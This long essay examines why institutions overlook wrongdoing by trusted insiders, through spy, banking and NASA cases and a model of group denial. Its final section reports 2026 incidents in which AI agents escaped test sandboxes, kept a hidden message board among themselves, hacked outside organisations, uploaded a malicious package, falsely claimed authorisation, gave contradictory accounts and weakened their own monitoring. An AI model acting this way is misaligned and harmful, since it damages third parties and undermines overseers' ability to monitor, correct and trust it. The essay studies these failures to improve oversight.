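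The same trick fooled the Abwehr, even though it was an experienced service. British intelligence caught the German agents sent to Britain, turned some of them, and used them to deceive the Abwehr until the end of the war. Judd sees the same reluctance to believe the worst on both sides. Better training would have saved many of SOE's agents, but it doesn't seem to be enough to make a service doubt sources it values.

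### The CIA's reports from sources controlled by Moscow

After Aldrich Ames betrayed the CIA's Soviet sources, the KGB could use some of them to send the Americans a mixture of true and false information, and could also supply new double agents. The CIA knew or suspected that the KGB controlled some of these sources, but it continued to send their reports to the White House and the Pentagon.

In *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*, CIA director John Deutch (1995) disclosed that readers of some of the agency's most sensitive reports hadn't been told about its suspicions of the sources. According to figures Deutch released that December, reported in James Risen's *Spy's Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies*, the CIA had sent out 35 reports from known double agents and 60 from suspected sources without a proper warning. Three of the 95 had gone to the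 president. CIA rules allowed officers to pass on such information if they clearly explained where it came from, so adding a sentence or two to each report would have been enough. According to Time's *The CIA*, officers kept sending reports without proper warnings even after officials discovered the Soviet ruse in 1991.

Officers in the division that ran the sources also described them to readers, and analysts elsewhere in the CIA had to rely on those descriptions. The division had lost nearly all its important sources, while the Pentagon kept asking for information on Soviet weapons. Its customers wanted reports on new missiles, and a note that the KGB might have written such a report would have made it much less impressive.

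Some of the officers reportedly believed that the information was genuine and that a warning would distract readers from it. *The CIA*, an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, argued instead that the agency's directors wanted to hide the loss of their real spies, because the president would have asked what had happened if the reports had suddenly stopped. The author conceded that there was no proof that would stand up in court, and the three former directors said they had known nothing about the reports. For the officers who wrote the reports, sincere belief seems the more likely explanation. The KGB had to send some true information to make its agents credible, and an officer who had worked with a source for years could easily overestimate their ability to tell which information was true.

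Deutch also described the CIA's counterintelligence work as neglected, poorly staffed and lax. That could explain why the CIA took so long to identify double agents, and perhaps why it sent out some of the 60 reports from sources it merely suspected. It doesn't explain the other 35 reports well, because somebody had already done the difficult work of identifying their sources as double agents, and adding a warning takes only a minute.

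Deutch strengthened counterintelligence, brought analysts and counterintelligence officers into new cases from the start, and had a body outside the clandestine service review sensitive reports. He also told managers to stop rewarding officers mainly for the number of sources they recruited. An officer who is promoted for recruiting has little reason to reject a double agent, who is probably easier to recruit than a genuine source because he is trying to be recruited. The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* reports a former CIA historian's estimate that East Germany, Cuba and Moscow fooled the agency with nearly 100 false recruits.

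The false information seems to have done less harm than some senators feared. Senator Arlen Specter said it might have cost billions of dollars in unnecessary weapons. Deutch found that its effect on weapons programmes ranged from negligible to measurable "only on the margin".

### Curveball

An Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had built mobile laboratories for biological weapons. American agencies badly wanted sources inside Iraq because UN inspectors had left in 1998. The Defense Intelligence Agency passed on almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. The Silberman-Robb commission, which investigated American intelligence on Iraq, found in 2005 that the agency's human intelligence service hadn't tried to validate him. Analysts also discounted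 early signs that he was unstable.

In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had biological weapons. Both major official investigations found that this part of his case relied mainly on Curveball, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made up the story.

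His case only partly matches the others, because Germany controlled access to him and the CIA could not question him before the war. American officers may have had a motive to leave his story alone, but they would also have found it hard to check. It is also unclear how far up the agency the doubts about him reached. Some CIA officers said they had warned their superiors, but John McLaughlin, the agency's deputy director at the time, said he hadn't known before Powell's speech that the information came from a likely fabricator.

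### Nick Leeson and Barings

Banks measure success in money, so a trader's apparent value is easier to see. Nick Leeson ran futures trading in Singapore for Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank. He was supposed to profit from small price differences between Singapore and Osaka by buying Japanese contracts in one market and selling the same contracts in the other, which carries very little risk. Instead, he made large bets and hid the losses in account 88888.

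The Board of Banking Supervision, which oversaw the Bank of England's work as a regulator, investigated the 1995 collapse of Barings. It compared the profits Leeson reported with what he actually made.

| Period | Reported profit | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | £21 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | £185 million |
| January and February 1995 | £18.6 million | £619 million |

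The losses totalled £827 million, including about £2 million from 1992. Barings collapsed on 26 February 1995, and the Dutch bank ING bought it for £1.

Leeson could hide the account because he also ran the settlement office, which recorded his trades and paid for them. In most banks, the settlement office would have exposed a false trade by comparing the trader's records with the exchange's. In August 1994 Barings' internal auditors warned that Leeson could override the controls and recommended taking settlement away from him. They also noted how much the Singapore office's profits depended on him. He was still running both trading and settlement when the bank failed.

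He also needed a lot of cash, because a futures exchange makes traders deposit money to cover their losses. Barings had sent Singapore £221 million by the end of 1994 and £742 million by 24 February 1995. Staff in London couldn't match his requests to particular trades. Some asked questions, but they kept paying. A nearly riskless business shouldn't have earned so much, let alone needed hundreds of millions of pounds that nobody could trace to a trade.

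In early 1995 the bank's auditors found a gap of about £50 million in the Singapore accounts. Leeson gave inconsistent explanations and forged documents to support one of them. His managers treated the matter mainly as a breakdown in procedure. They expected to pay him a £450,000 bonus for 1994, and their own bonuses also depended on the profits he reported.

Poor systems also played a large part. Barings gave Leeson both jobs in 1992, when the Singapore office was small and he hadn't earned anything yet, so his success can't explain that mistake. One computer file sent to London included account 88888, but the software there didn't recognise the number and set the data aside, where an overworked settlement clerk could have missed it.

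His success better explains what the managers did after they were warned. The auditors had told them to put another manager in charge of the settlement office, which would have cost little compared with the money at stake. The regulators in London mainly blamed poor management. Inspectors in Singapore were harsher and found some of the senior managers' claims of ignorance hard to believe.

### Jérôme Kerviel and Société Générale

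Jérôme Kerviel, a junior trader at the French bank Société Générale, was also supposed to take little risk. By January 2008 he had bet about €50 billion on European share indexes and hidden the bets by entering false trades that appeared to cancel them out. The bank lost €4.9 billion closing his positions after it discovered them.

Its internal inspectors later counted about 75 alerts concerning his trades between 2006 and January 2008. Staff closed them in several ways:

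- When operations staff asked about a strange trade, Kerviel often called it a mistake and cancelled it. He then entered a different false trade. The original problem had disappeared from the system, so staff considered it solved.
- When accountants found differences between two sets of records, he gave them technical explanations. Some of these made little sense, but the accountants accepted them or corrected the figures without asking why he had entered the trades.
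- When Eurex, a derivatives exchange, asked about his trading in November 2007, the bank's compliance staff based their reply on what he told them. Eurex wrote again, and they did much the same.
- When staff asked for evidence of a trade, he sometimes forged an email from the supposed other party.

The fraud ended in January 2008, after a false trade produced an unusually large risk figure. Kerviel named Deutsche Bank as the other party, but when his employer contacted Deutsche Bank, it knew nothing about the trade. Earlier checks had mostly relied on Kerviel's own explanations.

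This case fits the overwork explanation better than the others do. The people who closed the alerts mostly worked in support departments and didn't share the credit for Kerviel's profits. They usually followed their procedures, which required them to correct an anomaly but not to find its cause. The alerts went to different departments, and nobody put them together. Kerviel's immediate manager left in January 2007 and wasn't permanently replaced for more than two months, and the new manager had no experience as a trader.

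At the end of 2007 Kerviel's secret bets were about €1.4 billion in profit, and he used false trades to conceal most of it. But his bosses saw his reported earnings growing fast, and the inspectors criticised them for not asking how a trader with such small risk limits could make so much. Kerviel has always said that his superiors knew what he was doing and tolerated it while he made money. The courts convicted him anyway, but in 2016 an appeal court reduced the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because the bank's weak controls had contributed to the loss.

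### Telling protection from overwork

The most useful evidence in these cases is what happened after somebody noticed a problem. More clerks might have caught Kerviel earlier, or found the word "caught" in Lauwers's messages. But more staff probably wouldn't have led the CIA to put a warning on its 35 reports, because the officers already knew about the sources. A busy office can reasonably postpone a six-month investigation, but lack of staff is a weak excuse for omitting a one-sentence warning, which takes little time to write.

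MI6 and SOE offer the clearest comparison between people who had the same evidence but different stakes, although the two services also differed in experience. The bank cases are harder to interpret. At Barings, some of the London staff who questioned Leeson's requests for cash had little to gain from his success, but they kept paying because the managers above them trusted him. A valued employee can therefore escape scrutiny even from people who get no credit for his work.

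Both explanations can apply at once. Suppose an auditor is responsible for 100 traders and has time to examine 20. She would sensibly start with those who are losing money, because their losses are already a problem. A dishonest trader who reports false profits will then never reach the top of her list, even though she has no stake in his success. Hiring more auditors or choosing some of the 20 at random would help in this case. Neither would do much if a manager read the auditor's warning and left the trader in charge of settlement.

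Five known disasters can't show how often institutions are more lenient with successful people. A better test would compare how the same institution handles similar alerts about different people. If a bank's staff close alerts on profitable traders faster and with less evidence than identical alerts on mediocre ones, they are being lenient because those traders are profitable. The bank has a staffing or systems problem instead if staff are equally careless with both groups.

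## How an organisation can gain by not knowing

A manager who shields a star salesman is usually protecting herself. Her company may also benefit, at least for a while, if nobody finds out that his sales are fake. It keeps reporting the income, and its directors can truthfully tell a regulator that they know of no problem.

### What it means for an organisation to deceive itself

A person who deceives himself seems to need both to know the truth, so that he can hide it, and not to know it, so that he can be fooled. An organisation escapes this puzzle because people in one office can know the truth while people in another believe the falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* gives two meanings of group self-deception. It can mean that most of the members are deceiving themselves, or that the group as a body has committed itself to a belief despite having evidence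 against it. For example, a board can record in its minutes that the accounts are sound when half the directors privately doubt it.

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2011) sets a strict test for self-deception in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*. One part must hold an accurate representation of a fact, another part must hold an inaccurate one, and the first must control what the second learns. An accounts department that hides a fraud from the board would meet that test, but this is employees deceiving their directors. It becomes organisational self-deception only if the directors helped to keep themselves from finding out.

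Suppose a charity's treasurer is stealing. One trustee leaves the bank statements unopened because she is afraid of what they will show. Another reads them, sees that £40,000 is missing, and decides that a transfer must be late. The chairman has told the staff to bring him solutions rather than problems, so nobody shows him the statements. An investigator can later prove what the second trustee saw, but will struggle to prove that the chairman knew anything. This gives leaders, who usually have the most to answer for, a reason to arrange not to be told.

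### How denial spreads

*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) presents a mathematical model of when denial spreads through a group. For example, the partners of an investment firm might all have staked their savings on one trader. They then all see a letter from a bank that has no record of the trades he reported. Each partner can accept the news and stop bringing in clients, or explain it away and carry on. If the trader is a fraud, every new client adds to the debts that the partners will share.

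The model uses these symbols:

- e is 1 if a partner carries on and 0 if he stops, and ē is the average of e among the others.
- c is the cost to him of carrying on, and m is the cost of suppressing the news, for example by avoiding people who would mention it.
- θ is the value of the project. It is θH if the news is good and a lower number, θL, if the news is bad.
- q is the chance, at the start, that the news will be good.
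- α is the weight of his own choice in what he finally receives, and 1 − α is the weight of everyone else's.
- s is how much hope or dread about the outcome matters to him while he waits.
- λ is the share of the others who accept bad news.
- r is how far he trusts the good news he remembers. If he always explains bad news away, he would remember good news in either case, so r is only q.

His final payoff is θ × [αe + (1 − α)ē]. Before it arrives, he pays any costs and also feels s times the payoff he expects. Leaving out discounting for time, his gain from denying bad news is:

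gain = −m − c + (1 + s)αθL + s × r × [θH − θL + (1 − α)λθL]

The others' attitude enters only through λ, which is multiplied by θL. If θL is negative, other people's denial makes the bad outcome worse. The truth is then more painful to face, so the gain from denial rises as more of the others deny, which makes denial contagious. If θL is positive, their denial softens the bad outcome and makes the truth easier to face.

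For the investment firm, let θH = 1, θL = −2, c = 0.2 and s = 1. The contrary case is a group of volunteers canvassing for a campaign that is doing worse than they had hoped, though each volunteer's work still helps. For them, let θH = 4, θL = 2, c = 1.7 and s = 0.2. In both cases, m = 0, α = 0.5 and q = r = 0.9. The table gives one person's total payoff after bad news.

| | Others accept the news | Others deny it |
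|---|---|---|
| Partner accepts it | 0 | −2 |
| Partner denies it | −0.4 | −1.5 |
| Volunteer accepts it | 0 | 1.2 |
| Volunteer denies it | 0.04 | 1.06 |

If the other partners deny the news, a partner who accepts it will lose 1 through their actions and suffer another 1 in dread while he waits. If he joins them, he eventually loses 2 and loses another 0.2 by carrying on, but his hopes in the meantime are worth 0.7 to him. His total loss is then 1.5 instead of 2, so he is better off joining them. If they all accepted the news, he would be better off accepting it too. The same firm, given the same letter, could therefore settle into either habit, though everyone does far better if they all accept the news.

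Both habits can last when (1 − q)(θH − θL) is less than (1 − α)(−θL) and s is neither too high nor too low. The firm meets the first condition, since the left side is 0.3 and the right side is 1. The volunteers can't all settle into one habit, because each does slightly better by doing the opposite of the rest. But they would all gain if everyone stayed optimistic, and Bénabou calls this kind of shared denial valuable group morale.

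Denial also hurts the partners when the trader is honest. Partners who explain away every bad sign can't fully trust a good one, so they worry even in good times. Averaged over good and bad news, denial leaves each partner worse off by 0.42, and 0.27 of this comes from the good times.

The model implies that denial should spread downwards more easily than upwards, because a clerk may lose his job if the directors are deluded, while the directors lose little if one clerk is too optimistic. It also implies that protection for whistleblowers has to exist before bad news comes, because the people in charge may all prefer not to listen once it does. In a second version of the model, people choose whether to find out the truth. If one person's ignorance leads him to take risks that could ruin his colleagues too, finding out becomes more frightening for them, so ignorance can spread in the same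 way.

The model assumes that everyone sees the same news, so it fits a firm where everyone has seen a suspicious letter better than one where the fraudster intercepted it. It also assumes that people can influence what they believe. Bénabou notes that Enron's employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and that most never moved their money although they could have. They may have been in denial, or they may have believed what their executives told them.

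### Believing something in order to persuade others

In Bénabou's model, denial makes the wait more bearable. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) propose in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. Someone who believes his own false story doesn't show the signs of lying or have to keep track of two versions. He may also be punished less if the truth comes out.

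The first advantage may be small, because most listeners are bad at spotting lies. The milder punishment probably matters more in an organisation, where investigators read emails instead of watching people's faces. A director who has never asked about a suspicious account can honestly deny knowledge of it, and has left no email to contradict him.

Scientific American describes an experiment by von Hippel and colleagues in which people were paid to argue that a man called Mark was good or bad. They processed the information about him in a biased way, convinced themselves, and then convinced others. In another study, Shakti Lamba and Vivek Nityananda asked students to predict their own grades and those of others in their tutorial group. Peers predicted higher grades for students who overrated themselves. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions data in which people rated high self-deceivers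 as less trustworthy.

Pinker accepts the theory of self-deception where there is an audience to fool, but not where people supposedly fool themselves to stay motivated. If a venture with a 35% chance of success is worth trying, a person can decide that 35% is enough. Believing the chance is 70% would distort every other decision that uses the number. Similarly, a sales forecast that a company's managers inflate to encourage the staff may also reach the auditor, who will then see nothing odd in inflated sales figures.

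### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket that rubber O-rings were meant to seal. Engineers had seen gas erode these rings on earlier flights. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the rocket motors, warned that the cold could cause a disaster, but company executives and NASA project managers rejected a delay.

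According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident blamed managers at Marshall and Thiokol. The commission found that these managers knew or ought to have known that the joints were dangerous, and that they didn't tell senior officials. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected the idea of misconduct and called the launch a mistake.

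Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that everyone at NASA knew about the erosion of the rocket's rings. The shuttle was an experimental craft and came back with something wrong on every mission. When a flight with damaged rings was followed by one with less damage, the engineers believed they had fixed the problem. When the damage exceeded what they had decided was acceptable, they thought the circumstances were too unusual to recur. Eventually erosion was so common that they took it as a sign the rocket was behaving as predicted. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

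The shuttle's safe returns were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. It had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's last flight. If the true risk had been 1 in 25 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights would have been 38%. If it had been 1 in 1,000, the chance would have been 98%. So the record was only about 2.6 times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher.

NASA's reviews should have caught the mistake, but the senior reviewers got their information from the project engineers. Each time the engineers judged the damage acceptable, their conclusion went up the hierarchy and became the basis for the next decision. The internal safety staff depended on NASA for money and authority, and couldn't run their own tests. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy". Like the charity's chairman, NASA's leaders didn't know how serious the problem was, but nobody had arranged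 for them not to know.

Vaughan's account still leaves some role for motive. NASA stopped flights for clearly dangerous problems, such as a cracked fuel duct, which suggests that its managers weren't indifferent to safety. But the schedule and budget left no time or money for a thorough study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to be surviving. Looking harder at the O-rings might have forced NASA to delay launches that helped secure its annual funding, and people can respond to that pressure without deciding to avoid the truth.

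In 2003 the shuttle Columbia was lost after a piece of foam struck it, and foam had struck shuttles many times before. Vaughan worked on the staff of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which compared the accident with the loss of Challenger and found few differences in their organisational causes. The board wrote that NASA "remained in denial" about the foam. Robert Trivers had already described Challenger as organisational self-deception, in which the people running NASA pushed unwelcome evidence into parts of the agency where they wouldn't have to think about it. His description fits the engineers' rejected warning, but Vaughan's is a better fit for their years of open discussion.

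### How to tell the explanations apart

If Vaughan's explanation is right, an employee who pads his expenses should get away with far more by raising his claims from £20 to £2,000 over two years than by starting at £2,000. This should be true even if the person checking the claims has no stake in the outcome and doesn't mind bad news. A newcomer who sees the £2,000 claim without the history should be more alarmed than the colleague who approved each increase.

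Bénabou's model predicts that the checker's judgement will depend on how closely her future is tied to the firm's, and it gives no special importance to small steps. A checker with her savings in the firm's shares and no prospect of another job should be readier to explain the claims away than a temporary worker with the same file. Her willingness to face the facts should also change with how much damage her colleagues' denial could do to her, even if the evidence against the employee stays the same.

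On von Hippel and Trivers's theory, the audience matters most, so the employee's manager should be more convinced of his honesty if she has to defend him to an outside auditor than if she only has to file the claims. These explanations can all apply in one office, but an institution could compare such cases to learn which matters most there.

### Evidence on wilful ignorance and biased judgement

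Laboratory experiments show that many people will avoid learning a fact that might oblige them to be generous. In a typical design, a person chooses between two payments, and the one that is better for him may or may not hurt a stranger. He can find out for free before he decides. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, in *Ignorance by choice*, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this kind. About 40% of participants didn't look. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could choose not to look than when they were told the consequences.

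Some of those people may have been lazy rather than afraid of the answer, so 40% is probably too high an estimate of deliberate avoidance. The drop in generosity is better evidence, since it shows that ignorance changed what people did. But these were individuals making small decisions alone. A manager who approves a payment without opening the supplier's file makes a similar choice, but she also has a career at stake and colleagues who may ask questions.

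Other experiments test how people interpret evidence they have already seen. Bénabou cites work by Guy Mayraz, who assigned people to buy or sell at a future price and asked them to predict that price. They earned money for accuracy, but their predictions still varied with what they stood to gain. In studies where people learned their rank on an IQ test, they gave too little weight to bad news and adjusted more accurately to good news. Some paid to avoid learning their exact score.

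Professionals seem to do something similar. Darwin Choi and Dong Lou found that investment fund managers traded more actively after a year of good results, as if they had become more confident in their skill, but didn't clearly cut back after a bad year. Ing-Haw Cheng and colleagues studied the personal house purchases of mid-level managers who turned mortgages into securities before the 2008 crisis. These managers were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market, and slower to sell as prices fell, than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. They would hardly have bought houses for themselves if they had known a crash was coming, so they probably believed in the market they were selling. That makes it less likely that they were lying, but they may have been sincerely wrong without avoiding any unwelcome information.

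An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when auditors have less reason to please the firms they inspect. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and normally chose and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 factories over two years and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. According to a summary of the trial published by 3ie, 233 of the factories entered a new system that assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent independent inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

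Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. The new system made the reports more truthful, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The trial shows that a client who picks and pays the auditor can keep unwelcome facts off the record, and that an institution can change this without finding more honest auditors. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. It is also weak evidence of self-deception, because repeated readings just under the limit look more like fabrication than wishful thinking.

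### Ordinary error seen in hindsight

A sceptic could reply that "self-deception" is often just a name for a mistake that looks foolish afterwards. Ignored warnings are easy to find in hindsight, and calling them denial assumes a motive that an inquiry may not have shown. Vaughan argues that at NASA, neither the O-rings nor the foam gave the clear signals of danger that people saw in them after the accidents. Pinker's test is demanding for the same reason. If nobody in the organisation had an accurate picture, he would call the failure error or bias, and the theory of self-deception would be "superfluous".

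The evidence for self-deception by whole organisations is thin. Bénabou acknowledged in 2013 that there was no formal study of motivated thinking at the level of a firm or market, and relied on case studies and official inquiries. Most of these concern disasters, so they leave out firms that dismissed a warning and were right. No one would have held an inquiry into a firm that explained away a strange letter about an honest trader.

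The sceptics' argument is weaker where a change in people's interests changes what they conclude, as in Mayraz's experiment. Ordinary error shouldn't depend on whether someone is a buyer or a seller. Such a test is much harder to run on a real company, but investigators can ask how hard it would have been to find out. NASA would have needed time and money to understand its O-rings, while the trustee who was afraid of the bank statements only had to open an envelope.

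The remedies also differ. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* says the engineers who worried about the cold didn't have enough data to persuade NASA's managers. If that was the main problem, a few tests of cold O-rings might have stopped the launch. More data wouldn't help the trustee, who leaves the envelopes unopened.

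## What the incidents of 2026 show about AI companies watching their own models

AI companies keep far better records of their agents than a charity keeps of its treasurer. For each task, they usually store a transcript of the agent's instructions, written reasoning and actions. Yet in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers days or months earlier. Some of the evidence was in transcripts nobody had read, and some was in alerts that staff had judged harmless.

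### Why companies call AI agents insiders

An agent that writes software or handles email needs passwords, files and permission to run programs, much like a new employee. Google DeepMind's plan to treat agents as possible rogue insiders came out in June 2026. In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should regard advanced models as powerful insiders who might make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. Two security executives give similar advice in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), including limiting agents' permissions and logging all their network activity. The same limits help against malice, mistakes and intruders, so companies can use them without a theory of a model's goals.

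Comparing AI agents to employees helps a company decide how much access to grant. It helps less when the company wants to find out what an agent did and why, because the evidence is so different. Few employers have any record of an employee's thinking. The FBI, for example, had no record of what Robert Hanssen was thinking when he searched its database for his own name. An AI company often has something close to that, since current models write out reasoning before they act, though they don't always write down everything that affects their decisions.

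Investigators can also return a model to the moment before a decision, change one fact, and see whether it acts differently, which was impossible with Nick Leeson or Aldrich Ames. They can repeat this test hundreds of times.

One model can run as thousands of agents at once. If investigators find a tendency in one copy, the others probably have it too, so a single case can teach them more than studying a single spy would. But every copy can also get past a monitor through the same weakness, and thousands of agents can do in a weekend what would take one employee years.

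### How long the incidents went unnoticed

The table gives the main dates for seven sets of incidents, all in 2026. One set comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

| Incident | Began | Found | Who brought it to light | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for outside investigators | September |
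| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | 24 July | Anthropic, in a search after OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents posting on a German wiki | May | By September | Outside researchers | September |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | First warning signs in spring, break-in on 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 16 and 21 July |
| The Institute's own test | During testing | By 4 August | The Institute | 4 August |
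| OpenAI agent reaching an outside chatbot | 20 September | About 15 minutes later | OpenAI's monitor | By 26 September |
| OpenAI agents weakening their monitoring | During routine coding | By 21 October | OpenAI | By 21 October |

These delays are shorter than the 12-month median for the frauds that the ACFE collected, but the comparison makes the companies look better than they should. A case that began in January and was discovered by October can't have gone unnoticed for more than about nine months, and any slower cases are still undiscovered. Agents also work much faster than embezzlers. The seven runs in Anthropic's four cases each lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, so they had already ended when the company found them.

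Outsiders sometimes noticed problems before the companies did. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) describes agents that used an obscure programming wiki as a message board, although OpenAI had meant them to read the internet but not write to it. The agents kept posting after the wiki's administrator began deleting their pages.

### The attack on Hugging Face

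In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since no model has ever solved 198 of them. Agents looking for ways to cheat got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

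The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows how many chances it had to notice:

- On 12 May an agent left a note in a shared software store, asking other agents for a file. Others found the store and began to exchange notes there.
- On 26 May agents used the store to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
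- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and saw the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop.
- On 5 July, after the software store had crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July.
- On 8 July agents reached the internet again, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.
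- On 19 July another alert prompted an investigation, and the next day OpenAI connected its agents with the attack.

The agents left traces that survived, and people looked at them. On 27 June the responders understood much of what they saw, but they apparently underestimated how serious it was, and what they knew didn't reach the right people. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't appreciate the message board or its importance in early July. The team that saw the activity in May, the responders in June and the responders in July each held part of the evidence, like the colleagues of the thieving storekeeper.

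The setting also suggested an innocent explanation. Network scanning from an accountant's computer would be alarming, but it is expected in a hacking test. Nidal Hasan's research on extremism similarly seemed to explain why he had written to an extremist. The hacking test explains the scanning better than it explains a message board between agents meant to be isolated from one another, or administrator control over a store meant to supply them with software.

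Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. To judge the decision on 27 June fairly, we would also need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion faster than OpenAI did. It detected the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI tools, and had cut off the agents' access by 13 July, about two days after the break-in began. It announced the incident on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI didn't realise what its agents had done until nine days after the break-in, which was 69 days after the first note on the message board. Hugging Face had the easier task in one respect, because nobody was supposed to be hacking its servers,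 whereas OpenAI had to distinguish forbidden hacking from the hacking it had asked for.

Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI. Two of them, Wijk and Cotra, work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third, Greenblatt, works for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly took part. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help their "peers". Employers rely heavily on tips from colleagues to catch misconduct, so it is a bad sign for a company if most copies of a model join in when they see others misbehaving.

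OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers couldn't question or rerun the main model, because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own staff. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they considered unreliable. They wrote that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

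### Anthropic's search through its transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to look for similar cases among its own models, which it calls Claude. Anthropic began searching 141,006 runs of hacking tests on 23 July and found three incidents the next day, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each incident, Claude was looking for a piece of secret information on a fictional company's computer. It had been told it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests had left a connection open. Claude got into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic managed to reach two of them before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

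The July search missed a fourth case. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked some. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR. They included a January run in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's systems. The search may have worked well on the transcripts it covered, but, like the FBI's hunt for a mole, it started from an incomplete list.

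Anthropic explained in September that it then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, most of them unrelated to hacking tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar severity.

Anthropic could hardly have done this without AI. At ten minutes each, reading the 9.2 million transcripts would take about 800 people a full year. But finding four known cases again is a small test of the search. A method that catches 80% of such cases would find all four about 41% of the time, and one that catches half would find all four about 6% of the time. Earlier searches had found these four, so they may be easier to find than others. The first scan would also have missed misconduct that left no sign of internet access.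 The reviewer was a Claude model judging other Claude models, which raises the problem of self-attribution bias.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software that runs a model during a test. According to Anthropic, the models had been misinformed and believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of a simulation.

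In September it blamed the models as well. It now thought they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, which it called biased reasoning, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It also admitted that it had relied too heavily on Claude's own statements when describing what the model believed. Société Générale's compliance staff had made much the same mistake when they answered questions from the Eurex exchange with what Jérôme Kerviel told them.

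The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote that the internet around it was simulated.

Anthropic tested this explanation in a way that would be impossible with a human suspect, by showing each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise such evidence, but interpreted it differently once it had committed to a plan.

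Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it was about to adopt the plan. When researchers added signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. But it still took actions outside the sandbox in roughly 45% of reruns, about as often as before. It abandoned its original route to uploading the package only when a message stated explicitly that it had reached a live host on the public internet. So the belief that it was in a simulation probably wasn't the main cause of its behaviour at that point.

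The model admitted possible real-world harm in 27% of cases when researchers described their question as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, but some of its answers contradicted each other, so they can't all have been honest reports of what it believed.

The other models had different faults. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. In 75% of reruns, it said it was authorised. When researchers asked who had authorised it and whether that covered a real company's systems, it conceded every time that it had no authorisation.

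The reruns also undermined a result in the July report that Anthropic had found encouraging. Anthropic's newest model, an internal research model, had stopped after identifying its target as real. When researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped only about 5% of the time. Anthropic now thinks the model may have stopped by luck the first time.

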